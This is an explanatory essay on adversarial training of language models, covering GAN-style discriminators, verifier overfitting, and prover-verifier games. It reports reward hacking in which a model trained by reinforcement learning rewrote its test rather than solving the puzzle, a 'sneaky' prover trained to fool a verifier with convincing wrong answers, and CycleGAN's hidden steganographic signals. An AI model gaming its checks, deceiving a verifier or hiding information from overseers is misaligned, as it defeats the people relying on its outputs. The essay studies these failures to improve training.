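de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, removed the likelihood stage altogether. Without it, a generator begins with random strings of words. A discriminator rejects all of them easily, so a single reward per sentence teaches the generator almost nothing. Their model, ScratchGAN, has a discriminator that judges the text after every token and gives a reward of 2D − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. They also used large batches of 512 or 768 sentences to average out the noise in reinforcement learning,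 and regularised the discriminator so that it would not memorise the training text. The larger batches helped most. "From scratch" needs a small qualification, since the networks still used word vectors from an earlier project.

ScratchGAN scored 0.015 on a version of FID for sentences, where lower is better, compared with 0.084 for an earlier design without likelihood training. None of 50 runs with different random seeds diverged or suffered mode collapse. On the larger of the two datasets, ScratchGAN did slightly better than likelihood training by this measure. But its perplexity on news text was 154, against 42 for the likelihood model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally probable words a model is choosing between, so lower is again better. Perplexity favours likelihood training, which optimises it directly, but ScratchGAN's samples also had obvious faults, such as one that began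 "Paul have got a fine since the last 24 game".

The generator unexpectedly avoided very short and very long sentences, even though a discriminator that reads word by word should easily notice when sentences are too short or too long. Giving the discriminator each word's position considerably improved the match between generated and real sentence lengths.

The 2020 survey *Neural Language Generation* still described text GANs as frequently unstable and extremely sensitive to their initial weights, citing a 2016 paper on GANs in general. ScratchGAN's 50 runs are evidence that this was not true of every text GAN. ScratchGAN's results fit better with the survey's other criticism, that the discriminator's signal can be too weak to teach fluent language.

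### Learning to reason from expert answers

A pretrained language model is already fluent, so recent methods use discriminators to teach it things other than grammar. In generative adversarial distillation, for example, the "real" text comes from a stronger model. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents a method for teaching reasoning on tasks that have plenty of expert answers but no automatic way to check new ones.

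RARO trains one language model in two roles. As the generator, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the discriminator, it is given that answer and an expert's, reasons about both, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The discriminator gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the generator gets a reward of 1 when the discriminator picks the generator's answer instead.

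Near the end of training, once the generator's answers are as good as the expert's, a discriminator that has to choose between them can only guess, so the generator's reward is randomly 0 or 1. The tie option avoids this by giving each role a fixed reward. The best settings on mathematics were 0.55 for the discriminator and 0.6 for the generator. The discriminator therefore does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55 per cent sure of its choice.

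On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RARO reached 54.4 per cent accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on the expert answers, reached 40.7 per cent, and reinforcement learning with a real answer checker reached 57.7 per cent. RARO was further behind reinforcement learning with a checker on DeepMath, a set of harder problems where checking an answer can be as difficult as finding it.

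| Parameters | Supervised fine-tuning | Best alternative without a checker | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3 billion | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO's lead over the best alternative grew with model size, from 3.6 to 8.2 points. The gap between RARO and training with a checker showed no clear trend. In poetry, where no checker exists, GPT-5 judged the largest model's poems better than expert poems in 25.0 per cent of comparisons after RARO training, against 5.9 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Rewards oscillated during poetry training but rose overall.

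RARO's discriminator learned something about correctness, even though it was trained only to tell expert answers from generated ones. Cai and colleagues had the smallest model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the discriminator to choose among them in a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 41.3 per cent with one answer to 53.6 per cent. At the ideal end point of GAN training, a discriminator could not help choose among the answers.

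They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the smallest model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3 to 35.9 per cent when the discriminator did not reason, and to 36.9 per cent when it judged each answer separately, as in an ordinary GAN. Both figures are about the same as the accuracy from supervised fine-tuning, so a pretrained model and reinforcement learning were not enough by themselves. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy to 38.6 per cent, but each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.9 points, so this smaller drop could be chance. That uncertainty covers only the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs.

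### Scoring the steps of a solution

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) checks final answers against an answer key and uses a discriminator to give feedback on the reasoning. It cuts each solution into slices of roughly 320 tokens at most, and the discriminator marks each slice 1 if it is sound and 0 if not. The generator earns 1 for a correct final answer, plus the fraction of its slices marked sound. A correct solution with eight sound slices out of ten earns 1.8, and a wrong one with nine out of ten earns 0.9. A correct solution never earns less than a wrong one, and when every attempt at a problem fails, the attempts with better reasoning still earn more.

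The discriminator works partly as a GAN discriminator and partly as a verifier. It has two rewards. The first is the original GAN objective, which rewards telling slices of reference solutions from generated ones. The second has half the weight and measures how well the discriminator's marks agree with the correctness of the final answer. The two can conflict when the generator writes a sound slice on its way to a correct answer. A low mark then raises the first reward, because the slice was generated, but lowers the second. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the discriminator beforehand on judgements from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

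On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0 to 61.3 per cent and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 43.7 to 53.7 per cent. Averaged over 30 runs, the first model solved about two more problems and the second about three more. On an easier test, where the smaller model started at 94.3 per cent, it gained only half a point. These gains are measured against the starting models, so they include the effect of rewarding correct answers and don't by themselves show how much the GAN objective contributed.

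### Multiplying correctness by human likeness

VARL, short for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, is the method that *Right in the Right Way* introduced in July 2026. The MIT team behind it wanted to keep the benefits of a correctness check while also teaching qualities that such a check misses, such as a programmer's habit of changing as little code as possible. The reward is a product:

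reward = C × D

The generator's reward is C × D. C is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the output is a demonstration, usually written by a person, rather than the generator's work. A correct output with a D of 0.7 earns 0.7, while an incorrect one earns nothing, however human it looks. The only generated outputs the discriminator trains on are those that pass the check, so it has to rely on differences from the demonstrations other than obvious mistakes.

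The team also considered using the logarithm of the odds, log(D / (1 − D)), in place of D. A correct output with a D of 0.2 would then receive about −1.39, less than the zero for a wrong output, so the generator could get a higher reward by being wrong. Using D itself keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

The product encourages variety. Suppose, for example, that 90 per cent of human bug fixes are small edits and 10 per cent are complete rewrites, while the generator's correct fixes have the opposite proportions. By the formula for the optimal discriminator, a small edit scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 and a rewrite scores 0.1, so the generator shifts towards small edits. If it made only small edits, each would score 0.9 / 1.9, or about 0.47, and a rare rewrite would score close to 1. When the generator's proportions match the human ones exactly, both kinds score 0.5.

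The first experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs with human corrections. When the model was trained on both the check and the discriminator's reward, its accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent, and its edits stayed close in size to the human fixes. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the check alone reached similar accuracy, but it often rewrote the whole program despite instructions in the prompt not to. With the discriminator's reward alone, the model learned to make small edits but did not become more accurate.

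This last result differs from RARO's, where labeling answers by their origin did teach correctness. This may be because RARO's discriminator reasons in words and has an expert answer for comparison, while VARL's assigns a number to a single candidate. RARO's tests are consistent with this explanation, but RARO and VARL used different tasks and models.

In the second experiment, the model wrote stories from prompts. Nobody can verify a story, so C came from a language model that compared it with a human story for the same prompt, and the reward combined two learned judges. A stronger judge, used only for evaluation, preferred VARL's stories to the human ones 22 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent. Training without the discriminator gave a slightly higher win rate but much less variety. More than half of the stories written without it had an ominous tone, compared with about a tenth of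 the human ones, and about 30 per cent were overwritten. VARL's stories were closer to the human stories in their mix of genre, tone, pacing and other features. The team reports one sampling temperature, 0.8, for all its settings. Given Caccia and colleagues' results, it would be useful to know how much of the difference in variety remains across a range of temperatures.

### A test that the model could rewrite

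The third experiment gave the model an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that tests its solution in another. The model had to return both files, so it could pass by rewriting the test. The team calls this hacking and measures it as the gap between the pass rates on the returned test and the original. Another model, o4-mini, supplied the demonstrations, and 10 per cent of them contained hacks.

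A model trained by reinforcement learning on the returned test soon stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Hacking rose briefly near training step 30 but ended at about 1 per cent. The team hypothesises that it fell because hacks became common enough for the discriminator to recognise them as the generator's work. This is consistent with the formula for the optimal discriminator. If hacks make up half of the model's passing solutions but a tenth of the demonstrations, a hack scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, while an honest solution scores about 0.64.

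However, if the model matched the demonstrations exactly, a tenth of its passing solutions would still be hacks, far more than VARL's final rate, so the optimal discriminator can't explain the whole result. Perhaps a model that has almost stopped hacking produces too few hacks for reinforcement learning to bring them back, but the experiment did not test this.

The team also tried to prevent hacking with a KL penalty, setting β to 0, 0.001 and 0.01, but hacking stayed above 96 per cent in every case. A rough calculation suggests that the penalty was too small. Suppose the starting model hacks once in 100 outputs. A model that always hacks, but writes its hacks as the starting model would, has a KL divergence from the starting model of log 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.01, the penalty for the whole output is about 0.05, while the reward for passing the test is 1. A much larger β might have removed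 the incentive to hack, but in the story experiment the stronger penalties already limited the improvement in quality.

The team found that adding the two rewards worked much worse than multiplying them in this task. Suppose a hack and an honest solution both get 1 from the check, and the discriminator gives the hack a D of 0.05 and the honest solution 0.6. Adding the rewards gives the hack 1.05 and the honest solution 1.6, so the hack still gets about two thirds as much. Multiplying them gives 0.05 and 0.6, so the hack gets a twelfth as much. In bug fixing, where the discriminator and the check conflicted less, the choice made little difference.

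### What the discriminator is allowed to see

In the story experiment, the discriminator read summaries of the stories written by another language model. Each summary had five headings, including plot, characters and style, with at most three sentences under each. When the team gave the discriminator the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, a shortcut that made the generator's story lengths swing widely during training. Rewards from the story judge were also lower.

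ScratchGAN had the opposite problem, because its discriminator made too little use of length until the team gave it word positions. In both cases, what the generator learned to imitate depended largely on what information the discriminator received. However, the model that wrote the summaries also assessed each story's coherence and originality, so some of the discriminator's apparent judgement may have come from the summariser.

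*Right in the Right Way* acknowledges that careful engineering, including a replay buffer, reduced the instability of training without eliminating it.

### What changed between the failures and the successes?

Large-scale pretraining is the most obvious difference. SeqGAN also used likelihood training before its adversarial stage, but it was a small network that learned from thousands of examples. The recent methods all start with models of more than a billion parameters, pretrained on enormous amounts of text. Pretraining can't be the full explanation, because RARO with a single-answer discriminator and VARL without its correctness check also started with such models and gained little or no accuracy over supervised fine-tuning.

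The task also changed. Early text GANs were trained to produce plausible sentences of any kind, which likelihood training already does well. Recent methods train models to answer particular questions, often from demonstrations that contain the answer but not the reasoning behind it. Supervised fine-tuning then has no reasoning to copy, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model try out its own. On DeepMath, fine-tuning on expert answers slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score, from 44.2 per cent to 42.3 per cent. The change of task probably explains a good part of the reversal, though nobody has measured how much.

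The best evidence is about how to design the judge. RARO did better when its judge compared answers in pairs and wrote out its reasoning. VARL did better with summaries on one task and with the product of two rewards on another. Each comparison changed a single component but covered only one or two tasks.

The effect of pretraining the discriminator is still unknown, because all three recent methods use a pretrained discriminator. The contribution of newer reinforcement-learning algorithms is also unclear. An experiment could separate these explanations by training a modern pretrained generator on the old task of writing news sentences, once against a small discriminator trained from scratch and once against a large pretrained one, and comparing each version with likelihood training at a range of temperatures.

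## Do verifiers overfit as discriminators do?

A discriminator trains for a long time on a fixed set of real samples and often memorises them. A verifier can similarly memorise the answers to its training problems. It can also learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of checking whether the solution is correct. There is direct evidence about this shortcut, but nobody seems to have measured how much verifiers memorise.

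### How a discriminator overfits

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained the image GAN StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs. In every run, FID fell at first as the images improved, then began to rise. The rise started earlier in runs with fewer photographs.

The discriminator's scores help explain why. Its scores for real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart as it became more confident. FID began to worsen at about the point where little overlap remained. The discriminator also scored real photographs held out of training more and more like generated images.

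A likely reason is that the discriminator sees the same real images repeatedly, while almost every generated image is new to it. Familiarity is therefore a reliable sign during training that an image is real, but a new photograph is unfamiliar too. A discriminator that relies on familiarity gives the generator poor feedback. Karras and colleagues found that the discriminator came to rely on a handful of features, so the generator could make images that were otherwise nonsensical.

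They proposed a measure of this overfitting:

r_v = (train − validation) / (train − generated)

Each term is the discriminator's mean raw score for the training photographs, the held-out photographs or the generated images. If the means are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, r_v is (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.5, so the held-out photographs score halfway between the other two groups. A value of 0 means the discriminator isn't overfitting, and a value of 1 means it gives held-out photographs the same mean score as generated images.

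A large dataset doesn't necessarily stop a discriminator from memorising its training data. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, tested BigGAN's discriminator on ImageNet, which has more than a million images. Whichever form of regularisation they used, its accuracy was above 98 per cent on the training images but only 50 to 55 per cent on the validation images, about the same as guessing. With less data, validation accuracy can be worse than guessing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, trained BigGAN on 10 or 20 per cent of CIFAR-10. The discriminator's training accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent, while its validation accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

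BigGAN still improved the record FID on ImageNet from 18.65 to 7.4. Brock and colleagues considered memorisation compatible with the discriminator's role, which they described as "not explicitly to generalize, but to distill the training data" into a useful signal for the generator. That defence works for a network that developers can discard after training, but not for a verifier, which has to judge solutions to new problems.

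### Augmentation and its leaks

The usual remedy for overfitting in image recognition is augmentation, which means altering the training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. A classifier can learn from a rotated photograph of a cat because the label "cat" is still right. But in a GAN, the generator learns to copy whatever the discriminator classifies as real. If the real images are rotated, the generator will make rotated images too, which researchers call leaking.

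Zhao and colleagues tried shifting images sideways or up and down at different points in BigGAN's training on the whole of CIFAR-10:

| Images that the program shifts | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 19.16 |
| Real and generated images, but only when training the discriminator | 100.13 |
| Real and generated images, when training either network | 9.04 |

Shifting only the real images made the shifts leak into the generated ones. Shifting both real and generated images, but only when training the discriminator, did much more damage. The discriminator then classified altered images with over 90 per cent accuracy but recognised fewer than 10 per cent of the generator's unaltered images, which it had to score when the generator trained. The method worked only when the discriminator always saw images altered in the same way.

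Karras and colleagues used this arrangement with 18 kinds of alteration, each applied with probability p. An alteration can leak if the original distribution can't be worked out from the altered one. Suppose the original photographs are all upright, and the program turns 60 per cent of images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. Then 55 per cent of the altered photographs will be upright and 15 per cent will face each of the other ways. A generator can match those proportions only by making upright images. If the program turns every image, 25 per cent will face each way whatever the generator makes, so it can't learn which way is up. In practice, leaks were unlikely as long as p stayed below 0.8.

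The best value of p depends on the amount of data and changes during training, so they had the program adjust it automatically. Using r_v for this worked well but needs held-out images, which are scarce when data is scarce. They therefore preferred a second measure, r_t, the average sign of the discriminator's scores on training images. The program raises p when r_t is above 0.6, which means that more than 80 per cent of the training images have positive scores, and lowers it when r_t is below 0.6. This is adaptive discriminator augmentation. Zhao and colleagues compared it with their own fixed set of alterations on subsets of the face photographs:

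| Training photographs | FID without augmentation | FID with adaptive augmentation | FID with fixed augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.16 | 5.46 | 5.05 |
| 10,000 | 14.75 | 8.13 | 7.86 |
| 5,000 | 26.60 | 10.96 | 10.45 |
| 1,000 | 62.16 | 21.29 | 25.66 |

Augmentation helped most when data was scarcest. When Karras and colleagues trained on all 70,000 faces and their mirror images (140,000 images), every kind of augmentation at a fixed strength made FID worse. They did not test why, but they had found with 10,000 images that stronger augmentation reduced overfitting and also slowed learning. With 140,000 images there was probably little overfitting to reduce, so augmentation only slowed learning.

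However, the gap between a discriminator's scores on training and held-out images seems a better guide to whether augmentation will help than the number of images. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, small shifts improved BigGAN's FID on the full ImageNet dataset from 7.62 to 6.80. ImageNet is large and far more varied than a collection of faces, but BigGAN's discriminator had still memorised it.

Two simpler remedies did not work. Making the discriminator smaller generally harmed StyleGAN2 and did not prevent overfitting. BigGAN also got worse with a smaller discriminator or with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. Starting from a GAN already trained on other images gave good results quickly, but without augmentation FID soon worsened again. Verifiers usually start from pretrained language models, so pretraining may similarly reduce the amount of data they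 need without stopping them from memorising the data they get.

*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a survey by De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), still lists overfitting among the main challenges for GANs with little data.

### Can a verifier memorise its problems?

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, so memorising the problem's wording alone doesn't help it tell them apart. But the verifier can memorise the final answer. It could then score every solution to its training problems correctly from the last line alone, but it would have no basis for scoring solutions to a new problem.

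One way Kirchner and colleagues' training procedure limits the harm is by training the prover and verifier on separate halves of the data. The prover's rewards then come from problems whose answers the verifier could not have memorised during that training. If both used the same problems, a verifier that had memorised the answers could score the prover's solutions accurately without depending on the reasoning in them, and the prover would not learn to write solutions that can be checked. With separate halves, the same verifier's scores would be inaccurate during prover training, so the weakness might show up.

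The verifier may still have seen some problems from the prover's half before the game began. The mathematical text used to fine-tune the prover beforehand included some of the original training problems, and the verifier started from a model prepared in a similar way. When the team repeated the experiment without mathematical fine-tuning, training followed much the same course, which suggests that this overlap did not drive the main results.

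The 100,000 synthetic problems also make memorisation harder, although Kirchner and colleagues added them so that a shortage of data would not limit their study of how the game develops. ChatGPT wrote the problems, and some of the stored answers may be wrong. In a preliminary check, verifiers trained on real and synthetic problems had similar accuracy on test problems.

Restarting the verifier from its original weights each round stops memorisation from building up across rounds. A GAN discriminator normally isn't restarted this way. However, each new verifier trains on the same half of the problems and can memorise their answers again. In Kim and Lee's version, which also restarts its models, the verifier trained on about 8,000 problems, with 16 solver solutions to each, a faithful and a sneaky translation of each solution, and four passes through the data. The verifier therefore reads a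 solution to each problem 128 times in a single round, which gives it many chances to memorise the problem's numerical answer.

### Measuring r_v for a verifier

r_v can understate a verifier's overfitting if we adapt it by simply replacing real images with correct solutions and generated images with incorrect ones. Suppose a verifier has memorised its training answers and learned nothing else. It gives 2 to solutions that end in the memorised answer, −2 to other solutions to those problems, and 0 to every solution to a new problem. Then r_v is (2 − 0) / (2 − (−2)) = 0.5, which looks like moderate overfitting, although the verifier cannot tell right from wrong on new problems.

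The measure behaves differently because a discriminator treats unfamiliar images as generated, whereas a verifier's training data contains familiar solutions of both kinds. An unfamiliar solution has no reason to look incorrect. A better measure for verifiers would compare margins, meaning the average difference between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem:

1 − (margin on held-out problems / margin on training problems)

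The memorising verifier has a margin of 4 on its training problems and 0 on new ones, so it gets 1, which means complete overfitting. A verifier whose margin falls only from 4 to 3 gets 0.25. Margins also suit Kirchner and colleagues' scores, because training compares those scores only within a problem.

The other measure, r_t, does not carry over, because a good verifier should give nearly all correct solutions high scores.

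Comparing the verifier's margins on training and held-out problems would be easy when the prover and verifier train on separate halves of the problem set, because the prover's half can serve as the verifier's held-out set. The solutions should come from a prover that has not yet trained against that verifier. Otherwise, the test would mix the verifier's memorisation with the effects of training the prover to fool it.

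Nobody seems to have published r_v, or an equivalent gap, for a verifier in this kind of game. Kirchner and colleagues report that their verifiers became better over the rounds at choosing correct solutions to test problems, so the verifiers were not relying on memorised answers alone. We can't tell how much they had memorised without the matching figures for training problems.

### Recognising the author

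A verifier can do well on new problems without checking any mathematics. Suppose 95 per cent of the helpful prover's solutions are correct, compared with 5 per cent of the sneaky prover's, and the verifier can tell the two apart by their writing style. If it accepts everything in the helpful prover's style and rejects everything in the sneaky prover's, it will be 95 per cent accurate, misjudging only the helpful prover's wrong solutions and the sneaky prover's correct ones. If the sneaky prover then learns to write in the helpful prover's style, the verifier will accept every wrong solution the sneaky prover writes.

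Neither r_v nor the margin version would detect this, because the styles are the same on training and held-out problems. The verifier has overfitted to the authors in its training data, so the problem appears only with a new author or an old one whose style has changed. The shortcut may also slow further learning, because once style explains 95 per cent of the labels, only the remaining 5 per cent give the verifier much training signal for assessing the mathematics.

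Developers could remove the shortcut by balancing correct and incorrect solutions separately for the helpful and sneaky provers, so that knowing the author would reveal nothing about correctness. Kirchner and colleagues say that each prover in the verifier's training mixture supplied equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, but they also say that correctness was strongly correlated with authorship in every round after the first. They probably balanced the two roles together, since one language model plays both. Balancing each role separately would take more computation, because a helpful prover that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has to write 20 solutions on average to produce one wrong one.

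Kim and Lee's game happens to reduce the correlation between authorship and correctness. Their faithful translator keeps the solver's answer, and the solver was right on only 57 per cent of test problems. If all the sneaky translator's answers are wrong, a verifier that recognises only the author will be right on 57 per cent of faithful translations and 100 per cent of sneaky ones, or about 78 per cent overall. To identify the many wrong faithful translations, the verifier has to use more than authorship. With a more accurate solver, authorship would predict correctness better.

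### The separability test

Kirchner and colleagues tested how easily a model could tell the two provers apart. They saved the prover every 400 training steps and collected a small set of solutions from each saved version, half helpful and half sneaky. They trained a separate, very small classifier on each set to predict which prover wrote each solution. The classifier had to be small because a strong one could identify the prover by checking the mathematics, even if the two styles were identical.

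The measure of the classifier's success was its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen helpful solution above a randomly chosen sneaky one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. The easy differences in style had almost disappeared, so the later verifiers had less to gain from recognising a solution's author.

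The result doesn't rule out that a verifier larger than the test classifier could pick up subtler differences. The sneaky prover also took longer in later rounds to produce mostly wrong solutions, so for part of the last round the two roles may have looked alike because both were still solving the problems correctly. And the test covers only the provers' writing, not how the verifier responds to it. A more direct check would compare the verifier's scores for the helpful prover's correct solutions with those for the sneaky prover's. A consistent difference would suggest that the verifier responds to authorship or style, although clearer writing could explain some of it.

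### How the prover's reward affects separability

Kirchner and colleagues compared two rewards for role-playing provers, and the provers became hard to tell apart under only one of them. Their preferred reward, Signed Relative Convincingness (SRC), is based on a solution's margin over the batch average. The margin counts against a solution whose correctness does not fit the role, and solutions that are not above average get −1. The alternative, Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC), gives a solution the verifier's score if its correctness fits the role and −2 otherwise.

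Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions to one problem, with an average score of 0.5:

| Sneaky prover's solution | Verifier's score | SRC reward | CGC reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.2 | −0.7 | −2 |
| Correct, less clear | 0.8 | −0.3 | −2 |
| Subtly wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Obviously wrong | −1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |

Both rewards favour the subtly wrong solution, but the obviously wrong one gets the lowest reward under SRC and a higher reward than either correct solution under CGC. Early in training, when the prover rarely produces a subtly wrong solution, CGC therefore encourages any wrong solution, even an obvious one. Under SRC, the prover has a reason to stay convincing, which keeps its writing closer to the helpful prover's.

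This fits what happened in training. Under CGC, the sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly, its solutions became convincing more slowly, and the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between the second and fourth rounds and rose in later ones, so the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues hypothesize that the provers quickly settled into distinct styles, which gave the verifier an easy cue and little reason to learn about correctness. They did not test this separately, and they acknowledge that CGC might have done better with other settings or more rounds. The two rewards also differ in scale and in how they treat weak solutions, so the distinct styles may not be the only cause. A better test would keep CGC and balance correct and incorrect solutions within each role. If the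 verifiers then improved steadily, they had probably been held back by learning to recognize which prover wrote a solution instead of whether it was correct.

### Shortcuts in imitation learning

Robotics researchers had already found similar shortcuts in adversarial imitation learning, in which a discriminator compares camera recordings of an expert performing a task with recordings of a robot attempting it. The robot earns reward when its recordings look like the expert's. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms this way in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using 100 human demonstrations of each task.

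In one task, the arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could identify the expert from the layout alone, regardless of how the block was lifted. Its estimates for these training demonstrations were close to 1, but it classified 25 new demonstrations as the robot's. The robot learned much better when the team started its attempts from the expert's layouts, because the discriminator could no longer use the layout to tell the two apart.

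In another test, the expert's gripper was a different colour from the robot's. New demonstrations from the same expert would show the same colour difference, so held-out data from that expert could not reveal that the discriminator relied on it. The memorised layouts are like memorised answers, and the gripper colour is like a prover's style.

Żołna and colleagues' remedy uses recordings that contain no useful information about the task, such as the first ten frames of each attempt, before the arm has done anything. A discriminator that can distinguish expert from robot in these frames must be using an irrelevant cue, so training penalises it whenever its accuracy on them is at or above chance. On the task with extra blocks, where the maximum reward was 200, the robot earned about 5 with ordinary early-stopped training, 30 with image augmentation added, 10 with the penalty added and 180 with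 both. Augmentation made exact memorisation harder but gave the discriminator no information about which features mattered.

A similar penalty could help verifiers. The opening lines of a solution often restate the problem before any calculation, so there is little legitimate reason for a verifier to score the helpful prover's openings above the sneaky prover's. Developers could penalise it for doing so, but they would have to exclude openings that already contain a mistake, such as a misreading of the problem, since the verifier should score those lower.

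Provers might have an easier time than robots for two reasons. As a robot improves, its behaviour becomes more like the expert's, so the discriminator has to rely increasingly on irrelevant features to tell them apart. A verifier doesn't have to do this, because correct and incorrect solutions still differ however similar the writing becomes. A prover also controls every word it writes, so a sneaky prover that gains from sounding like the helpful one can remove the cue, as it seems to have done under SRC. The robot has no such option because it cannot choose where the extra blocks start.

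Another approach is to look for features that remain useful across different sources of data. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) applies this idea to imitation learning. It describes spurious features as ones that do not generalise outside the training set, and one of its methods needs expert demonstrations from varied settings. For verifiers, the provers from different rounds could serve as the settings. A style that accompanies correct answers in one round may not do so in another, whereas a valid calculation should count in a solution's favour in every round.

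### Augmenting text

Image augmentation does not transfer directly to mathematics, because changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, whereas changing the colours of a photograph leaves a face recognisable. Safer changes include renaming the people in a problem, replacing apples with oranges, rewording sentences and changing the layout. A program could also change the numbers if it recalculated every step that depended on them. Such changes would make exact solutions harder to memorise, and new numbers would make a memorised final answer useless.

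Augmentation is easier for verifiers than for discriminators in two ways. Rewording a correct solution leaves it correct, so developers can add reworded solutions to a verifier's training data as they would for an ordinary classifier. Because the prover learns only from the verifier's scores, the changes also don't have to be differentiable, so another language model could do the rewording.

Rewriting could also weaken the author shortcut by putting every solution into the same plain style, much as the summaries in *Right in the Right Way* kept the discriminator from relying on length. But the rewriter might change the mathematics. If the sneaky prover writes that 5 times 9 is 36, a helpful rewriter might correct it to 45, and the verifier would then learn to reject a correct solution. Comparing the rewritten final answer with the original would catch that change, but it would miss a correction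 to a faulty step if the final answer stayed the same.

The GAN results suggest that a verifier trained only on rewritten solutions may misjudge the prover's own wording, like the discriminator that saw only shifted images in training. Developers should therefore leave some training solutions unaltered or also rewrite the prover's solutions before scoring them.

Alterations can also leak into the generator's output. Karras and colleagues examined a method that trains a discriminator to give the same score to an image and a shifted copy. The generator was then not penalised for shifting its images, and they came out shifted. Training a verifier to ignore names would do no harm, even if the prover started using unusual ones. But if the verifier learned to ignore the order of the steps, the prover could jumble them without losing reward, which would make its solutions harder for people to follow.

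*reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models, the learned judges used in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, on transformed inputs and looks for ways to make them more robust. A similar test for verifiers could reword solutions without changing their correctness, then measure how much the scores change. To look for the author shortcut, it could rewrite the helpful prover's wrong solutions in the sneaky prover's style, and vice versa. A verifier that checks the mathematics should reject a wrong solution in either style.

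## Do provers exploit verifiers as generators exploit discriminators?

An error in a discriminator or verifier harms training only if the generator's or prover's outputs come to depend on it. This has happened in both GAN and prover-verifier training, though "exploit" doesn't always describe it accurately. In the best-known GAN cases, the discriminator failed to penalise a fault that something else in training favoured, but it probably didn't score faulty images above clean ones.

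The difference affects how a flaw spreads. If a judge misses a flaw, flawed outputs score the same as sound ones. Training then doesn't discourage the flaw, but the flaw becomes common only if it is useful in some other way. If the judge rewards the flaw, flawed outputs score higher than sound ones, and training makes them more common even if the flaw has no other use.

### The droplets in StyleGAN's images

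StyleGAN, the predecessor of the StyleGAN2 model in the augmentation experiments, left blobs resembling water droplets in most of its images. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) traced them to a step inside the generator.

The generator represents an image as a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each record one kind of pattern. StyleGAN rescaled every map separately to a standard mean and spread, which can destroy information about how strong one map is relative to another. The generator can get around this by producing a single extreme value, which appears in the image as a droplet. For example, suppose a 64 by 64 map has a standard deviation of 1. Changing one of its 4,096 values to 640 raises the standard deviation to about 10, so rescaling shrinks all the other values by a factor of about 10. The generator can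 therefore control the strength of the rest of the map by adjusting that one value.

This explanation began as a hypothesis, but the evidence for it is good. Removing the rescaling step eliminated the droplets completely. With the step in place, perhaps one image in a thousand had no droplet, and that image was badly corrupted.

Karras and colleagues found the droplets puzzling because a discriminator should be able to detect such a consistent mark. One possible reason the droplets persisted is that the generator couldn't easily remove them without damaging the rest of the picture. If a corrupted face scored worse than a face with a droplet, training would have preserved the droplet even if the discriminator slightly penalized it. FID didn't reveal the problem either. When the team replaced the rescaling step with a weaker one that produced no droplets, FID on faces moved only from 4.40 to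 4.39. People had noticed the droplets by looking at the images.

### CycleGAN's hidden signals

CycleGAN learns to translate images from one kind to another without matched training pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and a second, G, turns a map into a photograph. Two discriminators score how real the generated maps and photographs look. A further loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, penalises any difference between the original photograph and the one G rebuilds from its map. The designers hoped this would make the map represent what was in the photograph.

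A map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs fit the same map. G should have had to guess such details, but it reproduced them. In one case, it perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as solid grey. F had encoded the details in faint variations across the map, which Chu and colleagues made visible by increasing the contrast. Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction.

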